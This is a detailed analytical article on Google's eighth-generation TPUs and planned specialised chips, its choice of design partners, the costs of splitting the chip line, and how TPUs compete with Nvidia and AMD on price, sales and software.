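The 8i's larger on-chip memory is harder to assess. Google describes it as "keeping a model's active working set entirely on-chip" and says it matched the size to the KV caches of reasoning models. For Llama 3 70B, however, the chip's 384 megabytes would hold the cache for only about 1,200 tokens. A pod of 1,024 chips could hold about 36 of the 32,000-token caches. Gemini's cache may be much smaller per token, but for long texts Google's description seems plausible only if many chips share the cache or each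 keeps only the part it is using on-chip.

Google hasn't published how much it gains by having two chips. It says the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, and the 8t up to 2.7 times as much. But Ironwood is an older chip, so these figures also include the benefits of a newer design and four-bit arithmetic. A better test would run the same model on the 8t and the 8i.

The division between training and inference isn't strict either. Google says that "both chips can run various workloads". Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as inference, which makes sense because a model spends much of that training generating text. According to Tom's Hardware, Google also reused the training chip's silicon for secure inference in the TPU 8tx, but with a Boardfly network.

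### More specialised versions

TPU 8i Max, which Google announced in November 2026, puts two 8i chips in one package for models with very long contexts. Google promises twice the computing speed, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of a single 8i, or about 20.2 petaflops, 768 megabytes and 17.2 terabytes a second. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) also reports twice the HBM capacity, which would be 576 gigabytes, though Tom's Hardware lists the capacity as not stated.

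Dotson gives a million tokens as the standard context for the largest models. At Llama 3 70B's rate, the cache for that many tokens takes about 328 gigabytes, which is more than a single 8i holds even without the weights. The Max could store it, as could two linked 8i chips, but the Max has a shorter path between its two halves and fits twice the silicon in the same rack space. Because the Max doubles everything together, its arithmetic units would still be mostly idle during decode.

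Google is also working on a much more specialised chip, informally called Frozen v2, according to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*, which cites two people with direct knowledge of the project. The chip would have part of Gemini's architecture built into its silicon. Google employees projected that it could serve 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPU.

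An ordinary TPU makes many decisions while it runs, because it has to work with any model. Frozen v2 would fix some of those decisions in its circuits, so it would take fewer steps and move less data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, Google set aside an earlier design that would also have fixed Gemini's weights, because the next version of the model would have made the chip obsolete. Google could update the weights in Frozen v2, but not the fixed parts of the architecture.

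Fixing the weights would have removed the memory limit. The start-up Taalas has done this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and claims 17,000 tokens a second per user from a chip with no HBM. By the formula above, a TPU 8i running the same model at four bits per weight couldn't exceed about 2,150 tokens a second. But the Taalas chip holds only eight billion weights and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips.

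It is less clear how Frozen v2 would reach its projected efficiency. Weights that Google can change have to be stored in rewritable memory, and reading weights takes most of the time in decode. The design may keep more of the weights on the chip or save power in other ways. Google reportedly hasn't decided how much of the model to fix in the chip, and the projection comes from people working on a chip that doesn't exist yet. Google has not confirmed the project and told The Information that not every project goes into production.

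### Whether different chips need different partners

The argument for using several partners is that they have different strengths. Broadcom has the fastest links between chips, MediaTek is cheap, Marvell makes memory controllers, and AMD has CPU cores and experience in stacking chips. On this reasoning, Broadcom should get the training chip, which runs in pods of 9,600 chips, and MediaTek should get the cheaper inference chip. Several outlets described the eighth generation that way in April, including heise online in *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

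But Broadcom's Hock Tan has since said that his company supplies the 8i and MediaTek the 8t. If MediaTek also designs the 8t's I/O die, as Counterpoint reported, then Google gave the links for its largest pods to the company with the weaker reputation in networking. Google may have given MediaTek the 8t because the 8t is reportedly the simpler chip. Starting a new partner on the simpler chip would be sensible, but that reason has little to do with whether the chip is for training or inference.

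Marvell is a better match for one need, extra memory. Futurum argues that Marvell won its agreement with Google because it already had products for expanding memory and for computing near it. These could help agents, because servers often discard an agent's cache while the agent waits for a tool and then have to rebuild it, as *SAGA* points out. For 32,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B, rebuilding takes at least 0.45 seconds on an 8i. Copying the cache back from cheaper memory would take under 0.1 seconds at 128 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of a full-width PCIe 6 connection. A controller for that memory can work beside any TPU, though, so Google can hire Marvell for it without changing who designs the TPU.

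Futurum also suggests Marvell as the designer of Frozen v2. Broadcom is busy with high-volume TPUs, and Google reportedly plans to make far fewer Frozen v2 chips, partly as a trial. Marvell's role is an analyst's inference, and no report has named a partner.

AMD's CPU cores are a weak reason to hire it, because MediaTek and Broadcom could apparently provide a hybrid TPU too. Its experience in stacking logic with memory may be more useful. Ma and Patterson recommend placing the two closer together to speed up decode, and estimate that such designs can provide two to five times the usual memory speed per watt. They cite AMD's stacking work as an example. Stacks are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the logic could run slowly and stay cooler. Such a TPU would address the main limit on text generation, whereas adding CPU cores wouldn't. The citation shows that Google's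 own researchers knew of relevant AMD work months before the rumour, but it isn't evidence that Google has hired AMD.

Google can also make different kinds of TPU without adding design partners. It built all four TPU 8 systems from two silicon designs. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that this modular approach can deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". In 2023, when Broadcom was still its only design partner, Google released the low-cost TPU v5e, followed within months by the larger v5p. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *TPUv5e*, recommended the v5e for models with fewer than 200 billion weights.

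More chips may still require more partners because they require more engineers. Burke estimates that developing two chips at once on a yearly schedule doubles the engineering effort. MediaTek's arrival fits this explanation, since it joined for the generation that Google split into two chips. The need for engineers would also explain hiring AMD for a tenth generation with several chips, whatever those chips were for.

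### What a divided product line costs

Every new silicon design adds a one-off cost, which the International Business Strategies estimate puts at about $725 million for a large 2-nanometre chip. Suppose a specialised chip costs as much to make as a general one but does a fraction *g* more work. If Google buys *N* of them, it avoids buying *gN* general chips at a price *p*. The design pays for itself when *gNp* exceeds its cost, *F*, so Google needs at least *F*/(*gp*) chips. At $25,000 a chip, the price in the Anthropic sale, the numbers are:

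| Extra work per chip | Chips needed to recover $725 million |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1,450,000 |
| 10% | 290,000 |
| 39% | about 74,000 |

Google reportedly buys millions of each main TPU, so even a small improvement justifies a separate design. A low-volume chip such as Frozen v2 needs a much larger improvement to justify its own design. The projected gain of 6 to 10 times would probably be enough, but that gain is per unit of power, and the chip's price is unknown.

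Each combination of chip and model needs additional software work. Google's compiler handles the difference between the torus and Boardfly, so the same program can run on both chips, but making it run well takes more work. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, report that engineers spent hundreds of hours optimising the first open model for a new version of the software on Ironwood. One improvement used the SparseCores to combine results from different chips, which raised output by 4.1% to 14.2% on one set of tests. The 8i has no SparseCores, so engineers will have to adapt that improvement to the CAE, while the 8t can probably keep it.

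Hundreds of hours is little work compared with designing a chip, but it requires specialists and has to be repeated for other models. Google has the resources to do this for Gemini, but smaller customers may find it harder. Burke warns that the added complexity could make TPUs less practical for anyone who isn't working closely with Google.

Demand may also shift towards the chip that Google has fewer of. NAND Research says organisations that both train and run models now have to plan for two families of chips. Each chip can do the other's work with a limited loss of performance. An 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak arithmetic speed, and in the example above an 8t generates 72% as much text as an 8i. Google can also use spare 8i chips for reinforcement learning. Frozen v2 would be much less flexible, because it could only run models with Gemini's architecture.

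The cut in 8i orders that Kuo reported in November may reflect such a shift. Google Cloud's product page still described all four systems as "coming soon" that month, so if Kuo is right, Google's needs changed before customers could use any of them.

The greatest risk is that models change while a chip is in development. Bajarin writes that Google designs for the work it expects two to three years ahead, and other companies have guessed wrong when planning further ahead. Cerebras and another chipmaker, Groq, began about a decade ago with chips that used only on-chip memory. Language models soon became too large for it, and both companies had to add external memory. Future models could also depend less on memory speed. Ma and Patterson describe diffusion models, which generate a whole passage at once and then refine it. These need more arithmetic, so if they replaced today's language models,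 the 8i's extra memory speed would be much less useful.

Google can reduce this risk for itself because it designs Gemini and the TPU together. But Vahdat says the TPU has nearly 100 customers, and most have no such influence over the chips. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. If Google designs the TPU too closely around Gemini, the chip could by then be a poor fit for its largest user.

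## What several partners change in the competition with Nvidia

Google developed Ironwood with Broadcom as its only design partner, and that chip already runs at least one large AI model more cheaply than Nvidia's GPUs of the same period. More partners could make TPUs cheaper still and give Google more of them to sell. But they can do little about the fact that most developers know Nvidia's software better and many cloud companies don't want TPUs. AMD is also an awkward partner because it sells its own AI chips to several companies that Google wants as customers.

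### Using, renting and selling TPUs

Google competes with Nvidia partly by running Gemini and Search on its own TPUs, work that would otherwise require GPUs. It has also rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018. In 2026 it began selling complete TPU systems to other companies for their own data centres, which is Nvidia's main business.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, hasn't published a figure for TPU sales. In April it expected most of the revenue to arrive in 2027, according to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of its results call. In July it warned that the sales would reduce Google Cloud's profit margins in the short term, and said its own most advanced AI work had priority for TPUs (both remarks are summarised in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). By October, TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103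 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Google Cloud's total third-quarter revenue was $30.71 billion, up 103% from a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), compared with 82% growth in the previous quarter, by the figures in Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

In November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. Its data-centre business is about three and a half times the size of Google Cloud, and most of Google Cloud's revenue doesn't come from selling TPUs.

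Selling a TPU brings in much less than renting it out. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would pay $42 billion to rent 600,000 Ironwood chips. That is $70,000 per chip, or five years' rent at their estimated rate of $1.60 an hour. The chips that Anthropic bought outright cost about $25,000 each. The rent also covers the building, electricity and upkeep, so the difference isn't all profit. But selling a chip spares Google from having to find a building and power for it, and Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that power was Google's main bottleneck. They reported that Google often took up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre supplier.

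Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told analysts in October that the company had more than 100 "significant TPU customers". Google has also given the figure as "nearly 100". Neither count shows how much each customer buys, and the evidence for the best-known names varies a great deal.

| Company | Use of TPUs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom; $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, partly for TPUs | Anthropic's filing for its share offering |
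| Oracle | Will offer TPUs on its cloud from 2027 | Announcement by Oracle and Google |
| Meta | Among the largest users, with Google and Anthropic | Remark by an executive at the cloud company CoreWeave |
| OpenAI | Plans to buy TPUs | Press report and a job advertisement |

In *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Google's chips at roughly $400 billion, about half of its total computing commitments. That figure is too high for firm TPU commitments because it includes the whole Google Cloud contract, although Anthropic didn't disclose how much of that is for TPUs, and another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic only estimated it could spend from 2028 to 2031. The leases alone are about a fifth of the total. They still make Anthropic by far the largest known outside customer, so Google's sales depend much more on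 one company than a count of 100 customers suggests.

### How the chips compare

Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X, both new in 2026, have far more computing power per chip than either TPU 8. Their figures in the table come from *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), except for the FP4 speeds, which are double its FP8 speeds, the usual ratio.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
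|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 arithmetic, petaflops | 12.6 | 10.1 | 35 | 40 |
| HBM capacity, GB | 216 | 288 | 288 | 432 |
| HBM speed, TB/s | 6.5 | 8.6 | 22 | 23.3 |

Nvidia publishes two speeds for Rubin, 35 petaflops for training and 50 for inference, and some articles cite only the higher one. The 50-petaflop figure relies on a compression feature whose benefit depends on the data, so 35 is the fairer figure to compare with the TPU's. At 35 petaflops, Rubin has 2.8 times the arithmetic speed of the 8t. Memory speed matters more for generating text, and Rubin's is 2.6 times that of the 8i.

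These figures don't show which chip is cheaper to use, because the prices differ and no chip runs at its peak speed for long. Patel and colleagues write that even tests designed to produce high speeds reached only about 80% of the advertised speed on Nvidia's Hopper generation, 70–80% on Blackwell and 50–70% on AMD's MI300 series. In real training, Nvidia's GPUs typically reach about 30%.

The cost of a useful calculation is proportional to a chip's hourly cost divided by the speed it achieves, which is a fraction of its peak speed. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's rented Ironwood chips would match Nvidia's GB300 system on this measure if they ran at 19% of their peak speed and GB300 ran at 30% of its own. At 40%, which Patel's team thought Anthropic could reach, Ironwood's cost per calculation would be about 52% lower than Nvidia's. At 25%, it would be 24% lower. The outcome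 therefore depends heavily on the skill of the customer's engineers, and Anthropic employs former Google compiler specialists. GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the next generation, Rubin, will need a new comparison.

### The Ironwood test

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published what they described as the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. They compared it with two Nvidia Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. All three ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, with numbers stored in eight bits (FP8). Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the same chips processed the input and generated the output.

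| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens a second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that last test | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood cost about 19% less than the B200 and 34% less than the B300. The gap was widest at 20 tokens a second, where Ironwood delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. However, users waited longer for an answer to begin on Ironwood.

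Nearly all of this advantage comes from the assumed cost of the hardware. In the slower test, each Ironwood chip produced only 5% more tokens than a B200, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that a B200 costs about 1.43 times as much per hour. By the same arithmetic, at 100 tokens a second Ironwood produced about 14% fewer tokens per chip than the B200 but still cost less per token. The hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's own model and are not prices that a customer paid. If the B200's true hourly cost were 18% lower than SemiAnalysis assumed, the two chips would cost the same per token at 100 tokens a second.

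Google also had a large part in the result. It had picked Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new TPU software, and its engineers worked on the tuning with Inferact, which develops inference software. The TPU software was still in private testing, so most customers could not have repeated the result that month. The tests used random text, but agents resend much of the same text, and how the software handles this repetition can change the cost considerably.

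Nvidia did better in several cases:

- Its GPUs produced more tokens per chip at most speeds.
- The B200 was cheaper at a median response time of around 30 seconds.
- Nvidia kept its lead when its GPUs used four-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't process directly. The answers lose some quality at four bits.
- GB300 systems that used separate chips for input and output delivered about 30% more per dollar at medium response times, even when the comparison used Google's own lower cost for Ironwood.

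Google already uses separate chips for input and output in its own services but had not finished the version for customers. The 8i can also process four-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues expect these changes to make TPUs competitive in both cases, but by then Nvidia's comparable product will be Rubin.

### Cost, volume and variety

A lower chip price would reduce the cost of running a model only modestly, because the chip is just one part of that cost. In the earlier bargaining example, a credible rival cut Broadcom's price by a hypothetical $3,500 a chip, which is eight cents an hour over five years of constant use. The Ironwood test results imply a total cost of about $1.21 an hour for an outside buyer, so the saving would be about 7%. Ironwood's cost at 100 tokens a second would fall from $0.181 to about $0.169 per million tokens, increasing its cost advantage over the B200 from 19% to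 24%. Google might keep the saving rather than pass it on to customers.

Extra volume could matter more, at least for outside sales. Suppose Google gets five million TPUs a year and needs four million itself, leaving one million to sell or rent to others. If Intel's packaging raised the total by 10% and Google's own needs stayed the same, Google would have 1.5 million for others, or 50% more. In a shortage, customers who can't get a TPU will probably buy whatever they can, often a GPU. But only a partner with scarce capacity of its own would bring this benefit.

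Partners could also help Google release chips sooner. Patel and colleagues note that Google's sixth-generation TPU nearly matched the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 but arrived two years later, and that Ironwood became generally available one year after Blackwell. With more engineers working in parallel, Google could shorten the delay further or produce more specialised versions.

Nvidia also makes special versions, including one of its GB200 system for Meta, so this advantage isn't unique to custom chips. Meta's experience with AMD also shows the risk that a buyer's needs may change after it chooses a special version. According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a version with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks, which suits recommendation systems. Meta chose it before setting up TBD Lab, its team for advanced AI models, and they expect that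 team to prefer Rubin.

### What chip designers can't supply

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, which Meta originally developed, and run them on Nvidia's GPUs through Nvidia's CUDA software. Google long gave priority to its own system, JAX. Research teams at Meta used TPUs with an earlier version of PyTorch from 2020 to 2023, but Patel and colleagues say that version was unpleasant to work with and that Meta cancelled the contracts.

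Google is trying to fix this with TorchTPU, which lets a developer select a TPU in PyTorch in much the same way as a GPU. Google planned to release TorchTPU's code around mid-October 2026. But a program that runs on a TPU may still use it inefficiently. Recent TPUs do arithmetic on a grid 256 units wide, so when a model's attention calculations are only 128 wide, at least half the grid does no useful work. At a width of 64, which OpenAI chose for its open model gpt-oss, at least three-quarters of the grid is wasted. GPUs work on smaller blocks and waste much less. A model that suits the grid takes weeks to prepare, while one that doesn't may need new low-level programs before the TPU can match a GPU.

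This also limits how much the Qwen3.5 result can show about other models. Google could choose a different grid for a later TPU, but AMD and MediaTek could not solve the problem with a better chip layout.

Many of the companies that could offer TPUs to a wider market are also reluctant to do so. In spring 2026, executives from three leading neoclouds (young cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, told The Information that they didn't plan to adopt TPUs soon. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said that 99% of the demand his company saw was for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few customers who asked about TPUs had often worked at Google. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell to 90%, investing in that 90% would still make sense.

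These companies have reasons to favour Nvidia, which is their main supplier, an important investor and, in some cases, a customer that rents GPUs from them. "We bleed green at Lambda," said its finance chief, Chuck Fisher, referring to Nvidia's colour. But Robbins's argument would also apply to a company with no ties to Nvidia, because a neocloud that buys unpopular chips may not find anyone to rent them. More design partners would reduce that risk only if they made TPUs so cheap that customers began asking for them.

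Google has had to create other ways of reaching customers. It guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt so that Fluidstack could run TPUs for Anthropic, and it has agreed to form a joint venture with an investment firm that will lease TPUs. Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer them too. It will be the first of the largest cloud companies besides Google to do so, though EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) notes that Oracle disclosed neither capacity nor prices. Moadel's *Oracle Rises 5% as Google TPUs Come to Oracle Cloud* (2026) reports that Oracle also expanded its agreement with Nvidia on the same day.

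### Whether OpenAI got 30% off

Patel and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware just because it could have bought TPUs. Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* (2025) changed this to a "30% discount" that OpenAI obtained by threatening to buy TPUs.

According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia prefers to invest in its largest customers rather than cut prices, because lower prices would reduce its profit margin and alarm investors. They didn't report a price cut. The 30% figure comes from SemiAnalysis's model of OpenAI's costs, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia appears to have confirmed it.

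Such an investment amounts to a discount only if Nvidia pays more for the shares than they are worth. Suppose OpenAI buys $100 of GPUs and Nvidia invests $30 in OpenAI. If the shares Nvidia receives are worth $30, OpenAI has paid the full price, with $70 in cash and $30 in shares. If they are worth only $20, the discount is 10%. Even without a discount, the investment can still be valuable as financing for a company that needs cash quickly.

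Some evidence suggests that TPUs influenced Nvidia's behaviour. Parekh recalls that after OpenAI started renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025, Nvidia made a new deal with OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI hadn't deployed any. The order of events fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI was also talking to AMD and Broadcom and needed a huge amount of money.

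A true 30% reduction would lower the B200's cost in the September test from $0.222 to about $0.155 per million tokens, below Ironwood's $0.181. The B300, at $0.193, would still be slightly more expensive than Ironwood. Nvidia could therefore keep a large customer by offering it special terms, even if TPUs were cheaper at normal prices. Cutting prices for everyone would cost much more. At Nvidia's current sales, a 10% cut on data-centre products would reduce revenue by almost $11 billion a quarter, unless customers bought more.

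### Nvidia's replies

In November 2025, Nvidia publicly congratulated Google on the TPU's success, said it still supplied Google, and claimed that its own chips were a generation ahead and more versatile than custom ones. The September test supports the claim about versatility, since Google's engineers had to prepare Ironwood for a single model. It gives less support to the claim that Nvidia is a generation ahead, because a customer who cares about cost could reasonably have chosen Ironwood for that model.

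Critics had also accused Nvidia of circular financing, in which it invests in AI companies that then spend the money on its chips. In a reply that Wallstreetcn reproduces, Nvidia said it had invested $3.7 billion in private companies that quarter, or 7% of its revenue, and $4.7 billion so far that year, or 3%. It also said these companies raised most of their money from others and earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

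That was a reasonable answer in 2025, but Nvidia's support for its customers has since grown. According to Parekh, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will contain only Nvidia chips. Unlike with an investment, Nvidia may never have to pay this money, but the amount is more than 20 times what it had invested by that point in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote at the time that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

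Two months later, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs anyway. If the report is right, Nvidia's support secured a very large order but not an exclusive one. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to adapt its most advanced models to TPUs for both training and inference, which suggests that its interest in TPUs is more than a bargaining tactic.

### AMD as partner and rival

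AMD would help a competitor if it worked on the TPU. Investing.com's *Google's TPU success raises questions for AMD stock, says Bernstein* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein called the TPU's success "incrementally negative to the AMD narrative". AMD had told investors it would become "the viable second source" to Nvidia, and a widely available TPU could take that place. Bernstein also thought AMD's close ties to OpenAI would be a weakness if Gemini overtook ChatGPT.

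So far the TPU hasn't stopped AMD's growth. AMD's data-centre revenue doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year*). Microsoft and Anthropic have announced that they will install AMD's newest accelerators, and Anthropic's order is for two gigawatts. Bernstein had noted that "compute scarcity" left room for both GPUs and custom chips. Competition from the TPU would matter more to AMD if supply caught up with demand.

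AMD could still gain from the work, because Google would still make TPUs if AMD refused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AMD earns $10,000 on each accelerator it sells and that Google could build 80% of the planned hybrid TPUs without AMD's help. If one in ten of the remaining TPUs replaced an AMD sale, AMD would lose an average of 20% × 10% × $10,000, or $200, per planned TPU. AMD would be better off if it earned more than $200 in profit on each one. The loss would be larger if Google had no good alternative to AMD.

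A TPU contract would also suit AMD's strengths. Shan and colleagues write that AMD was the first company to ship data-centre chips made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and the only one using the most advanced form of SoIC stacking. AMD's MI455X has 3,470 square millimetres of processor silicon in one package, more than any other chip now shipping. Yet it is only 14% faster than Nvidia's Rubin at FP8, because AMD's processor design is less efficient. In a TPU, Google would supply the architecture and the software, two areas in which AMD trails Nvidia.

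The same analysis suggests that AMD couldn't fully replace Broadcom. AMD's high-speed links are weak enough that its new rack needs Broadcom's switches and more than 550 other Broadcom chips to restore the links' signals. If Google hired AMD for a whole TPU, it would probably still need fast links from Broadcom or MediaTek.

A TPU contract could also appeal to AMD financially. AMD has promised shares to OpenAI and Meta to win orders for its accelerators. Shan and colleagues calculate that the shares could be worth up to 105% of what the customers pay for the hardware, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and the customers buy enough. At that price, OpenAI's maximum of 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. Unless Google also asked for shares, a TPU contract could be more profitable for AMD's shareholders than some sales of AMD's own chips.

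Google has more reason to hesitate, because a design partner learns years ahead how large a chip will be, how much memory it needs, when it should ship and roughly how many the customer wants. AMD could use that knowledge when setting prices for OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, or when reserving memory and packaging for itself. Copying the technology would be harder. If a new accelerator takes about four years from first plans to large-scale use, AMD had already made most decisions about its own 2028 chips by the time of the rumour, so what it learned from Google could mainly influence later ones.

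Rivals have combined their chips in one package before. In 2018 Intel sold a laptop processor that paired its own CPU with a graphics chip from AMD, its direct competitor in processors. Google could limit what AMD learns by keeping the compute die's design to itself and having AMD supply a CPU chiplet that connects through an agreed interface. That would be harder if Google also wanted AMD's help with packaging, because engineers who stack chiplets need to know where each one draws power and produces heat. Google already accepts a similar risk with Broadcom, which designs OpenAI's custom chip, but Broadcom doesn't sell an accelerator of its own.
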